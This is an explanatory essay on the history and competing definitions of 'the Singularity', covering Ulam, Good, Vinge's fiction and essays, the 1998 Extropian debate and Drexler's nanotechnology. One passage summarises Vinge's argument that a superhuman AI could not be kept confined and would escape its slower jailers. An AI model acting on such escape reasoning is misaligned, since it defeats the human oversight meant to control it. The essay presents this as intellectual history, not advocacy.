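# What "the Singularity" Means: Competing Definitions in Futurism and Science Fiction

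## Where the word came from

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a turning point in human history that some science-fiction writers, futurists and computer scientists expect, usually because they expect minds more intelligent than any person now alive. Writers have used the word this way since the 1980s without agreeing on what it means. Some mean the point past which a storyteller or forecaster can no longer describe the future. Others mean the world after that point, in which tiny machines build objects atom by atom, people copy their minds into computers and nobody has to die of old age. Still others mean runaway growth in technology, intelligence or the economy, and a few reject the word and speak of a horizon instead.

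People can therefore agree that "the singularity has begun" and mean different things by it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He was talking about artificial intelligence that surpasses human beings, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In August the payments company Stripe told its investors that 1 January had marked the "beginning of the singularity", in a letter reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Stripe's leaders were talking about business statistics. In a passage of the letter that appears in the newsletter post *the silicon god delusion*, they describe "a large inflection in long-run trends" and give the example of a jump in the number of new firms, which could happen without any machine cleverer than a person. TechSpot (2026) remarked that the company was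 "presumably using another definition of the term".

Facts alone would not settle Altman's version either. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, was considering the same events as Altman, including an attack that OpenAI's models had just made on another company's platform, but he used a stricter test. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself before the word applied.

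### Singularities and horizons

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its values grow without limit near that point. The standard example is 1/x. At x = 1 it equals 1, at x = 0.1 it equals 10, and at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000. At x = 0 it has no value, because no number multiplied by zero gives one. The function behaves normally everywhere else, including on the other side of the singularity, where x = −1 gives −1.

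A hyperbolic growth curve has a singularity, a definite date on which the formula reaches infinity, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a hundred years, the next takes fifty and the one after that twenty-five, so infinitely many doublings take two hundred years in total. Exponential growth has no singularity because every doubling takes the same amount of time, so the quantity becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

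Physicists use the word for places where their equations break down in a similar way. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter curves space and time, and at the centre of a black hole the calculated curvature grows without limit. The newsletter essay *Is This the Singularity?* likens this gravitational singularity to dividing by zero. Most physicists do not take the infinity literally. They read it as a sign that the theory no longer applies there, much as Newton's law gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, which no two real planets ever reach.

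The inside of a black hole is hidden by its event horizon, not its singularity. No signal from inside this boundary, not even light, reaches an outside observer. *Is This the Singularity?* conflates the event horizon with the singularity, placing the limit of observation where spacetime breaks down. The limit is much further out. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has about four million times the mass of the Sun, and its event horizon is some 12 million kilometres from its centre. Outside observers agree on where the horizon is, whatever their distance from it, and it does not recede as a traveller approaches.

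The traveller can also cross the horizon, and at a black hole that size would notice nothing special, because gravity pulls on head and feet almost equally. At a black hole of ten solar masses, the difference in pull would tear the traveller apart before the horizon. Light from the stars still comes in after the crossing, but no message gets out, no engine can take the traveller back, and the singularity is at most about a minute away. Friends watching from a safe distance never see the crossing. They see the traveller slow down near the horizon, redden and fade.

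The horizon people see at the seaside is nearly the opposite sort of thing. It is the line where the curve of the Earth cuts off the view, and its distance follows from a right-angled triangle. One side is the Earth's radius R, another is the line of sight that just touches the water, and the longest is R plus the height h of the observer's eye. By Pythagoras' theorem, the line of sight is about √(2Rh) long, ignoring a tiny term. In kilometres, this is about 3.57 times the square root of the eye height in metres. Someone on a beach with eyes 1.7 metres above the water can see about 4.7 kilometres. From a cliff 100 metres up, the view reaches nearly 36 kilometres.

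This horizon moves with the observer, so nobody can reach it. A boat that seems to sit on it is floating in ordinary water, and its crew see a horizon of their own. Climbing widens the view, but an observer has to be four times as high to see twice as far.

Futurists have borrowed from all of these senses, often without saying which one they mean. Someone who thinks that progress will become infinite has something like 1/x near zero in mind. Someone who thinks that nobody can see past a certain date is describing a horizon, and it matters a good deal whether people can cross it or it recedes as they approach.

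### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in a memorial article, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after his friend John von Neumann, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

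Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence, but it supports less than its reputation suggests. It is a paraphrase, and Ulam does not make clear whether he or von Neumann came up with the word. He also does not mention thinking machines or superhuman minds in it. The sentence just before it concerns von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science because people's interests could move on to "entirely different things". Ulam discusses von Neumann's work on computers three pages later without mentioning the singularity again. It is also risky to rely on single words, because Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter accompanying the first draft that the piece was "written in haste" and still uncorrected, though there would be time for changes.

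"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/x heads for infinity near its singularity, but near an essential singularity a function takes almost every possible value again and again, so its values further away give no hint of what comes next. The phrase may have been a joke about this. Elsewhere in the memoir, Ulam describes von Neumann's political forecasts as "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Such an extension cannot pass through a singularity. But "essential" is also an ordinary English adjective, and the sentence makes sense read that way.

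Machines enter this history with the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good developed the article from talks given in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good argues that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

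People often stop quoting there, but the sentence goes on to add a condition, included in *Is This the Singularity?*, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also assumes, without saying so, that improvement would speed up. It might not, even if each machine can design a better one, because each step might be smaller or harder than the last. Whether improvement would speed up is still one of the main disputes about the idea.

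*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, treats Ulam's sentence and Good's passage as early examples of one theme, accelerating technological change that quickly leads to a state that challenges the present human condition. That description fits both, but it is loose. Ulam reports an acceleration without giving a cause, while Good describes a loop in which machines build better machines and does not use the word "singularity" in the passage. Someone could consistently expect ordinary technology to upend human life within a century and still think Good's loop impossible.

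Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and novelist, connected the word with intelligent machines. He began speaking about the idea in the 1980s and set it out in a 1993 essay, arguing that people would soon create superhuman intelligence and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He later explained that the name was a metaphor from general relativity, which had taken the term from mathematics, where it suggested "a place where a smooth simple model fails". He did not think that anything would become infinite, and conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He also knew of von Neumann's earlier use, and said that his own covered only one particular form of progress.

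### The Extropians and the 1998 exchange

Much of the early argument over Vinge's idea took place among the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. The circle grew up around a magazine, *Extropy*, which Max More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow started in 1988. The first issue ran to 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement. More was a British philosophy student who had moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate. The Observer (1995) reported that he had been the first person in Europe to sign up with the American company Alcor to have his body frozen after death. The magazine's title was a new word meant as the opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and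 capacity for improvement.

A reporter for the Ottawa Citizen (1995) found "a loose association" of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. *The Politics of Transhumanism* says their goals included longer life, greater human powers, expansion into space and a social order that would arise without central direction. The magazine also covered machine intelligence and uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. In 1991 the group opened an email list. The Extropy Institute, which More headed, described the list as its most popular service.

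The word could easily pick up new meanings on the list. Some members cared most about living for centuries and others about artificial intelligence, and both groups could call what they were waiting for the Singularity. In a message to the list on 16 September 1998, Vinge wrote that discussions of his writings had "more often than not spread out to things quite different". That same day den Otter (1998), another member, replied to a post in which Michael Lorrey maintained that the Singularity always lies in the future and that nobody will ever reach it.

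By then the list was trying to define the idea more precisely. Robin Hanson, an economist then working at Berkeley, had organised a discussion of Vinge's concept alone. Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment in writing. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge answered each by name. Then, from 6 to 20 September 1998, Vinge, the commenters and anyone else who wished to join debated the concept on the Extropians list.

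Those who did not comment included Good, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. The thirteen who did comment included three science-fiction writers (Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick) and several Extropians, More among them. Sandberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, also commented. Many of the thirteen strongly criticized Vinge's claims, but few thought the subject silly. The record mostly lacks an outsider's case against the whole idea, of the kind an economist like Varian might have made.

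Hanson planned to hold everyone to the views of Vinge, the person most associated with the word. On 11 September he admitted that this had had limited success, because many people preferred to discuss their own concept of the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate until somebody built a specific model on it. After Vinge's message to the list, Hanson decided he had been wrong to assume that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold the discussion together. He now thought that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

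## The Singularity as the limit of what science fiction can describe

Vinge first encountered the Singularity as a practical problem in writing stories, years before he had a name for it. Hanson's summary leaves out this part of the idea, which had bothered Vinge longest.

### A story nobody could write

"Bookworm, Run!", the first story Vinge sold in the United States, came out in *Analog* magazine in March 1966. Scientists have connected the brain of its hero, a chimpanzee, to a computer. In Blaschke's *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, Vinge said the ending touched on what might follow if people kept amplifying intelligence this way.

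The obvious sequel was a story about the first human being to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he did once try something similar. In his notes to the collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), he recalled that the rejection letter from John W. Campbell, *Analog*'s editor, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge wrote that he had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss" (quoted in Leggiere 1998, *True Names...And Other Dangers*). He added that the same problem comes up every time anyone considers creating intelligences greater than our own.

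Taken literally, Campbell's objection is about what any author can do. An author can say that a character is the greatest genius who ever lived, and readers will usually accept it, but it is harder to show the genius doing something brilliant. Suppose she plays chess far better than the author. The author can write that she found a brilliant move and that the hall gasped, but cannot work out the move, because anyone who could would already play that well. The author might copy it from a real game between stronger players, but if the character is cleverer than everybody, there is nobody to copy from.

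Novelists can write characters somewhat cleverer than themselves, mostly by taking longer to think than the characters do. An author who spends a year on a one-minute conversation has about half a million minutes to work out what a quick-witted character says in one. A detective novelist can also choose the murderer first and lay the clues afterwards, so that the detective reasons from the clues back to an answer the author already knew. Both methods make a character faster or better informed than the author, but neither gives the character an idea that the author could not have had.

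The chimpanzee story was possible because a chimpanzee with a computer in its head is still close enough to a person for a person to write, but the sequel was not, because a human enhanced by the same amount would be too intelligent for the author to portray. Earlier writers had avoided this problem in similar ways. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on the Singularity mentions Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) and Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), in which characters of very low intelligence stand in for the superhuman ones an author cannot portray directly.

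Vinge went a little closer to this limit in *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world. One of them, Mr. Slippery, gains so much computing power that his ordinary self becomes "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The image conveys the size of his expanded mind but hardly any of its thoughts. In his notes to the 1987 collection, Vinge writes that the most writers can do is creep up on the Singularity and "hang ten on its edge", like a surfer with ten toes over the nose of the board.

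### The 1983 column and *Marooned in Realtime*

The name dates from a 1982 panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he had been struck there by how different things would soon be if anyone ever built a machine with human-level intelligence. The result would be "in some sense unknowable", he said, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

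Vinge published the idea in a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of the science and science fiction magazine *Omni*. He wrote that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The physics is loose, since the event horizon is what hides a black hole's interior, but the comparison works better for models. Vinge expected any picture of the future that people had based on their own past to fail, as the equations of general relativity do at the center of a black hole.

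Vinge believed that this singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it rules out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. He argued that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Catastrophes in science fiction usually make the future less familiar, but this one would hold back progress so that readers could still recognise the world. Vinge did something similar in *The Peace War* (1984), in which the authority that rules after war and plague bans most advanced technology.

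Vinge is usually credited with the modern idea, but Damien Broderick (2012), one of the commenters in 1998, complained that other writers often deny Vinge due priority by citing Ulam's report of the conversation with von Neumann. Vinge told *Locus* that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing".

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the sequel to *The Peace War*, Vinge wrote about the event without showing it. Both novels feature bobbles, spheres inside which time stops, so that people can skip thousands or millions of years without aging. In the sequel, a few people do so and find the Earth empty. As Brand (1999) retells it in *The Singularity*, they piece together what happened before the disappearance. Innovations that had once taken years were taking months, and then days, and then the record stops. The characters call this the Singularity, the point where "extrapolation breaks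 down" and only different models, which no human mind could follow, would work.

Campbell would have had little reason to object to this book, because nobody in it was present at the event and Vinge never has to say what the vanished people thought or wanted. The travellers who left latest have the best machines and the most to report, but even they left too early to see it. The main plot is a mystery on an ordinary human scale, the murder of a traveller who was left outside when her companions' bobbles closed and who lived out her life alone in real time. A detective solves the murder. The book never settles what happened to everyone else, though it strongly hints that humanity outgrew the planet. According to Brand, Vinge predicted in a 1985 afterword that the real Singularity would arrive in his readers' lifetimes.

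### The argument of the 1993 paper

Vinge gave the reasoning behind the stories at VISION-21, a symposium that a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, starts from one cause, the creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence, and lists four ways it might happen:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
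- Large computer networks, together with the people using them, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the natural human intellect.

Three of the four routes start from human beings. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier to achieve than pure artificial intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He suggested that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get a top score on any written intelligence test. He doubted that the human origins of such people would help a writer describe them for long.

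Like Good, he thought that greater intelligence could produce still greater intelligence, and he added that each advance would take less time than the one before. He compared this with evolution. Natural selection takes generations to test a new design, because animals must live or die with it. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such trials much faster still would be as far from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He argued that at this point "our old models must be discarded", and he expected it to come between 2005 and 2030.

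Faster progress alone does not lead to Vinge's conclusion. If a thousand years of ordinary progress arrived in ten, the people living through it would be bewildered, but someone could still describe it. Vinge addresses this in a later passage, where he argues that nobody could keep a superhuman mind safely locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being the prisoner of jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the jailers' time, and sooner or later the prisoner would find a way out. Vinge called the superiority of a humanlike mind running very fast "weak superhumanity".

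Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" mattered more than a human-level mind that merely ran faster. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight. If not, extra thinking time cannot make up for some differences between minds, and a superhuman mind might differ from a human one in that way.

This distinction helps explain what fiction can portray, although Vinge did not make the connection himself. A novelist who spends a year on one minute of dialogue can imitate weak superhumanity rather well. Extra time does not help the novelist imitate strong superhumanity, just as it would not help a dog think like a human. But this analogy proves little if people have already crossed some threshold of general understanding that dogs have not, as several of Vinge's critics believed in 1998.

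He also expected the later world to be strange for a reason that has less to do with intelligence. He expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and he wondered what would happen when they could copy and merge pieces of a self, or when self-awareness could grow and shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought such an era would not fit even the usual frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds connected only by slow links such as speech. Most novels make the same assumption. A plot needs a character who wants something in the first chapter and is recognisably the same person in the last, so an author could face this difficulty even with characters no brighter than the reader.

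### The opaque wall

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the effects of the approaching Singularity. He meant above all writers of hard science fiction, who try to keep to real science and write specific stories about what technology may do. In 1993 he wrote that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place superhuman beings millions of years away, but careful extrapolation now led to the unknowable, and soon. Galactic empires had once seemed the domain of whatever came after humanity, and now even interplanetary ones did. He expected other creative workers to run into the same wall. He had heard that some comic-book writers already worried about how to create spectacular effects once technology could make everything visible look commonplace.

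This is testimony from inside a small profession, and Vinge did not count stories or survey writers to back it up. It is still better evidence than it might look, because hard science-fiction writers have to describe the future in detail, which forecasters rarely have to do. A novelist writing about how superhuman machines transform medicine has to say what the hospital looks like, what the patient is afraid of and who pays, and so quickly notices when there is nothing to say.

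Rapid technological change could also limit what science fiction can describe, even if nobody ever built a superhuman mind. In an interview with Salon (1999), Vinge recalled that in the early 1960s it had been easy to have ideas that did not come true for twenty or thirty years. By 1999 it was "very hard to keep up", partly because the people making new technology had picked up science fiction's habit of building scenarios. His complaint was that real inventors had become quicker, which left writers less lead time. Marc Stiegler had already given *Analog*'s readers a similar definition in 1989, one that did not involve superhuman minds. He described a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people.

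The audience is also part of the problem. Vinge told Blaschke that he liked both hard science fiction and stories on the grand scale of Olaf Stapledon, the British novelist who wrote histories of the future covering billions of years, but that the two now conflicted. Interstellar empires looked to him like post-human events, which he found sad, "since the present-day audience and I are not post-human". Even an author who could write a superhuman character truthfully would need readers able to follow, so a shortage of such characters in fiction does not by itself show whether the limits of authors or those of readers are responsible.

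Vinge states the idea most absolutely in Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, where he calls his version of the apocalypse "very narrow". He says that if people make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to machines smarter than any human, and that ends the human era. He says he used the word singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

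### Keeping superhuman minds offstage

Vinge described two workarounds to Blaschke for novelists who believe this. One is a disaster big enough to throw civilisation back to a lower level of technology, and the other is what he called "the gimmick I used in my space operas".

Vinge invented the Zones of Thought as the setting for *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999). He supposed that the laws of physics limit intelligence differently in different parts of the galaxy. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes four regions. The Unthinking Depths surround the galaxy's core, and intelligence cannot exist there. The Slow Zone comes next and includes the Earth. Its machines never become very clever, and nothing in it travels faster than light. The Beyond is further out, and there artificial minds can be superhuman, ships travel faster than light and countless civilisations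 trade and argue. The Transcend is at the edge, where intelligence becomes something like a god's.

The Zones turn the barrier, which was a date in *Marooned in Realtime*, into a place. A ship that flies outward reaches what a civilisation on Earth would have reached by waiting. This lets Vinge put superhuman minds and ordinary people in the same story while keeping them apart. The villain of *A Fire Upon the Deep* is an ancient artificial Power that wakes after five billion years and absorbs millions of civilisations. The characters learn where it is, get out of its way, and look for a weapon against it that they do not understand. Vinge called the Zones "a very tunable restriction on progress", and in his 1998 replies to the commenters he said he had tried to give himself a playing field for trying out the different possibilities.

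*A Deepness in the Sky* takes place 30,000 years earlier, in the Slow Zone, where characters can be human-sized because nothing else is physically possible. According to Vinge in those replies, progress there levels off after a few hundred years, and people look back on the twentieth century's hopes as the "era of failed dreams". He also proposed a half-joking rule, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which progress could level off even without the Slow Zone's physics. Moore's law is the observation that computer hardware keeps improving exponentially. The counterpoint is that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. Going from a thousand units of computing power to a million would then bring the same gain as going from a million to a thousand million, so exponential improvement in hardware would produce only linear improvement in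 effectiveness. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness".

When Vinge annotated his 1993 paper ten years later, he remarked that readers could now sort space adventures by how their authors dealt with superhuman machines (*Technological Singularity*, 2013). Writers had "a bag of tricks" for denying that such machines were possible or for keeping them away from the plot. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is a well-known example, with a galactic society that banned thinking machines long before the story opens. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a biological transformation quickly overtakes most people, but some characters are immune, which gives the reader someone to identify with. Other novelists have set their books after the Singularity, usually with a character old-fashioned enough for readers to follow.

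By 2005 Vinge estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventure had post-human or transhuman players in the background. In a talk that year to USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Vinge (2005) said that many hard science-fiction writers felt they had to address the possibility of the Singularity, if only to explain why they could keep it partly offstage. He admired the few who tried to do "the nearly impossible" and write an enjoyable story about characters who are moving beyond human understanding. He had little faith in his own guesses about what comes after the Singularity, and the part of the talk on software in that period is labelled "A tadpole speculates on wetlands management".

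In *Rainbows End* (2006), the novel he was finishing at the time of that talk, Vinge puts humanity on the brink of the Singularity within a couple of decades. His earlier characters had escaped it one way or another, as the magazine *Reason* pointed out in 2007. One character in *Rainbows End*, Rabbit, may be an artificial intelligence. Vinge shows only the figure that Rabbit projects and never establishes what is behind it, so he does not have to write its thoughts either.

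If superhuman minds are what keep a writer from seeing far into the future, assuming they never appear should let the writer see further. Vinge tried this in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a February talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on a scale of thousands of years. He first repeated the strong claim that events after the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that long-term thinking is therefore impractical in any future that contains one. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future, but for the talk he assumed it would not happen.

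The future he described begins like the Slow Zone. Programmers never learn to use the hardware they have. Big software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide the failures. In his example, human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point. After such failures people stop demanding faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends although no physical limit has stopped it. Neither artificial intelligence nor advanced nanotechnology ever arrives. He called these years the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined elderly enthusiasts wandering around their retirement homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

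Vinge then sketched what might follow over tens of thousands of years if the Singularity never happened. Nuclear stand-offs might return and end civilisation. Humanity might settle into a long golden age, with a smaller population, high living standards and very old people with youthful bodies. Or civilisation might fall and recover again and again, which he found more plausible than the golden age. He was willing to describe fifty thousand years without a Singularity but not the decade after one, so the limit he had in mind evidently depended on who would be making the decisions rather than on distance in time. Nobody knows whether any of these scenarios is right, and Vinge himself remarked on how often he said "Who knows?" in the talk.

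### The claim Vinge defended in 1998

In reply to the critics gathered by Hanson, Vinge defended a much more modest claim than those in the Omni column or the *Wired* interview. His replies begin from two points, which he repeated to the Extropians list on 16 September 1998, in one of the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). The first is that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and the second is that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

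In the second point, "less understandable" is a weaker claim than "unknowable", which one true prediction about the later world would refute. Something can be less understandable even if people foresee quite a lot about it. The second point also covers only forms of progress, whereas the 1983 claim was that the whole world would pass beyond understanding. Vinge added that the two points leave the shape of the later world entirely open, and that he liked speculating about it but usually began by admitting he had no business doing so.

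Vinge was surprised that Hanson's commenters mainly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He answered that the "mild form" was still very credible and that his intuition favoured the strong one, but he conceded that he had no conclusive argument for it. He had also come to find a tamer picture more plausible than he once did. The self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with an enormous amount of unconscious work going on beneath it, so that from outside it would seem like somebody with extraordinarily good intuition. A novelist could write that character, because the author decides how the plot turns out and can always make the character's unexplained hunches right.

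Vinge had not changed his mind. Five years later he told Blaschke, as he had said before, that the world after the Singularity was "intrinsically unknowable", and he made the flatworm comparison four years after that. He seems to have believed the larger claim but been willing to defend only the 1998 version among people who argued back.

Damien Sullivan, one of those people, thought that even the storytelling difficulty might be enough to earn the name. In a message he had sent to the list on 13 September, he compared the rich countries of the West with the High Beyond of Vinge's novel. He argued that companies already make things no single mind can grasp, such as a Boeing 747, so the Singularity has happened as far as superhuman achievement goes. In his view, joining human minds directly together would change little about what such organisations can do, but a great deal for the people in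 them. He described the Singularity "at its most basic level" as a science-fiction writer's inability to imagine stories past a certain amount of progress. By that test, he wrote, human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" would qualify, even if an economist watching the same events saw only a modest rise in national output.

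## The Singularity as a world of nanotechnology and unlimited lifespans

Many people who adopted Vinge's term cared less about the limits of what novelists could describe than about what their own lives would be like after the Singularity, and they thought they could already describe much of it. In this sense, the Singularity is the beginning of a world with specific features, such as nanotechnology and unlimited lifespans.

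The publisher's summary of Broderick's *The Spike*, whose title is his own name for the Singularity, predicts that machines will outthink people, that molecular engineering will supply food and building materials, and that everyone will become "effectively immortal", either by uploading or by getting a body that never sickens or decays. It promises a future "that even SF writers have been too timid to imagine". Vinge had also noticed writers' silence about such a future, but he attributed it to the limits of their intelligence rather than to timidity.

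### Drexler's world and Vinge's word

Most of the ideas in this version of the Singularity came from Eric Drexler, an engineer who had studied at MIT. *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (Drexler, 1985), a talk at a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe, described a technology that would let people live "indefinitely in perfect health". Drexler insisted that he had reached this idea by asking what engineers could build with tools that people understood but had not yet made, not by looking for a way to extend life.

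Drexler also openly recommended selling cryonics indirectly, by first interesting people in molecular machines. Cryonics is the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. He thought people resist offers of a way out of death because, throughout history, anyone who looked for one was wasting time. Molecular machines interest people for other reasons, such as rockets, computers and weapons, and he thought anyone who accepted the machines would find that long life follows. He left life extension out of the first part of his own talk.

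A year later, Drexler made the argument at book length in *Engines of Creation*. He expected artificial intelligence and molecular machinery to speed each other up until technology made "a great upward leap" and then halted, in many fields, at the limits set by natural law. "Beyond it, if we survive," he wrote, lies a world of machines that make whatever people tell them to make. Unlike Vinge, Drexler was willing to describe what came after the leap. A reader of both men could easily apply Vinge's term "the Singularity" to Drexler's leap, and then to the world that followed it.

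The Extropians' definitions show the word partway through this change. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a set of answers by David Krieger, Eric Watt Forste, Max More and others, defines the Singularity as the time when progress is fastest, and gives Vinge's limit on forecasting as a second meaning. Neither definition mentions immortality, but the answer about timing puts the "near edge" of the Singularity at about 2035, a phrase that implies an inside where people might live. The FAQ's list of ten basic books includes *Engines of Creation* and Marc Stiegler's fiction but nothing by Vinge.

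Broderick's book shows how central nanotechnology was to ideas of the Singularity by 1997. Broderick (1997) posted the book's index online that August under the heading *SPIKE*. According to the index, about 130 of the book's roughly 270 pages mention molecular nanotechnology, which Broderick calls "minting", as if objects were coins. About 60 pages mention uploading, while Vinge and death each appear on about 36. An index counts mentions, not emphasis, but a reader of the book would come away thinking of the Singularity mainly in terms of nanotechnology.

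### From atoms to cell repair

Drexler begins by noting that coal and diamond are the same atoms in different arrangements, and that the same is very nearly true of a cancer cell and a healthy one. Manufacturers have always handled atoms in bulk, by cooking, pounding and cutting. In living cells, however, ribosomes make proteins by reading instructions from a strand of RNA and joining amino acids in the order they specify. Drexler took ribosomes as proof that programmable machines of molecular size can exist.

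Drexler proposed to get from ribosomes to general manufacturing in two steps. Engineers would first learn to design proteins that fold into working machine parts. The protein machines would then build better machines from tougher materials, some as hard as diamond, by holding reactive molecules in the right position to bond. He called the result an assembler, a device that could build almost any stable arrangement of atoms.

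A single assembler would be too slow to make anything people could see. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and an arm placing a million atoms a second, the speed Drexler expected, would need about 1.6 billion years to build it. The scheme works only if assemblers also build copies of themselves. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so a ton of bacteria contains about 10¹⁸ cells, which a single cell could produce in sixty doublings. Some bacteria double in fifteen minutes and, with unlimited food, would reach a ton in fifteen hours. Drexler gave a similar estimate of "a day or so" for assemblers.

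In the early 2000s, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that the assembler could not work. He said a molecular arm would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but the fingers would not fit and atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes manage without fingers. Smalley replied that they work in water and make only the kinds of things found in living bodies. Drexler's argument seems weakest here. Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can follow a program, but they only join amino acids into chains. Nobody has shown whether protein machines can build the harder machines of Drexler's second step.

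If they can, the next step is a machine small enough to work inside a cell and able to identify what needs repair. Drexler compared the wires on the chips of the time, about three microns across, with a rod made from a single chain of carbon atoms, which is ten thousand times thinner. Shrinking a computer by that factor in all three dimensions cuts its volume by a factor of a trillion. About a million processors of the kind in the first Apple Macintosh would then fit into the volume of one human cell. A repair machine would need far fewer, and a memory holding as much information as the cell's DNA would take up about a thousandth of the cell's volume.

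Such a machine would repair tissue directly, whereas today's doctors mostly help tissue heal itself and so have to keep it working while it does. Cryonics Archive's *Cell Repair Technology* compares drugs to fuel additives poured in by a mechanic who has no other tools, and molecular machines to a full repair shop. Drexler adds that the repairer would not need to understand the disease. A liver can go wrong in countless ways but be healthy in rather few, so a machine could look for differences from the healthy range and correct them.

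### Ageing as damage

Drexler treated ageing as another problem of misplaced molecules. He argued that brittle bones, wrinkled skin and poor memory all come from damaged machinery and disordered structures, so machines that restored the structures of youth would also restore youthful health. One objection is that animals still die even though evolution has had billions of years to improve cell repair. Drexler answered that evolution had not selected for long life. A rat that spent its energy on careful self-repair instead of growing up quickly would probably be killed by a predator before it benefited, so rats evolved bodies that don't last long. Human bodies last somewhat longer, but the same trade-off shaped them.

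Designing the repair machines would still be a huge job, since their programs would have to cover hundreds of kinds of cells and hundreds of thousands of kinds of molecules. Drexler argued that even if the work would take human engineers a million years, AI systems that think a million times faster would finish it in one year.

Despite its light tone, that sentence makes the date of the cure for ageing depend on when very fast machine engineers arrive, and it assumes that the work is mostly thinking. Drexler did consider the need for experiments. He expected assemblers to build tiny apparatus in minutes and run a million trials at once. But if a repaired tissue goes wrong only after thirty years, a year of trials won't reveal it, however many run side by side. His best reply would be that the repairers are copying a known target, the tissue of a healthy twenty-year-old, and need not wait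 to see whether it works. Whether that is enough depends on whether ageing consists entirely of differences a machine could detect.

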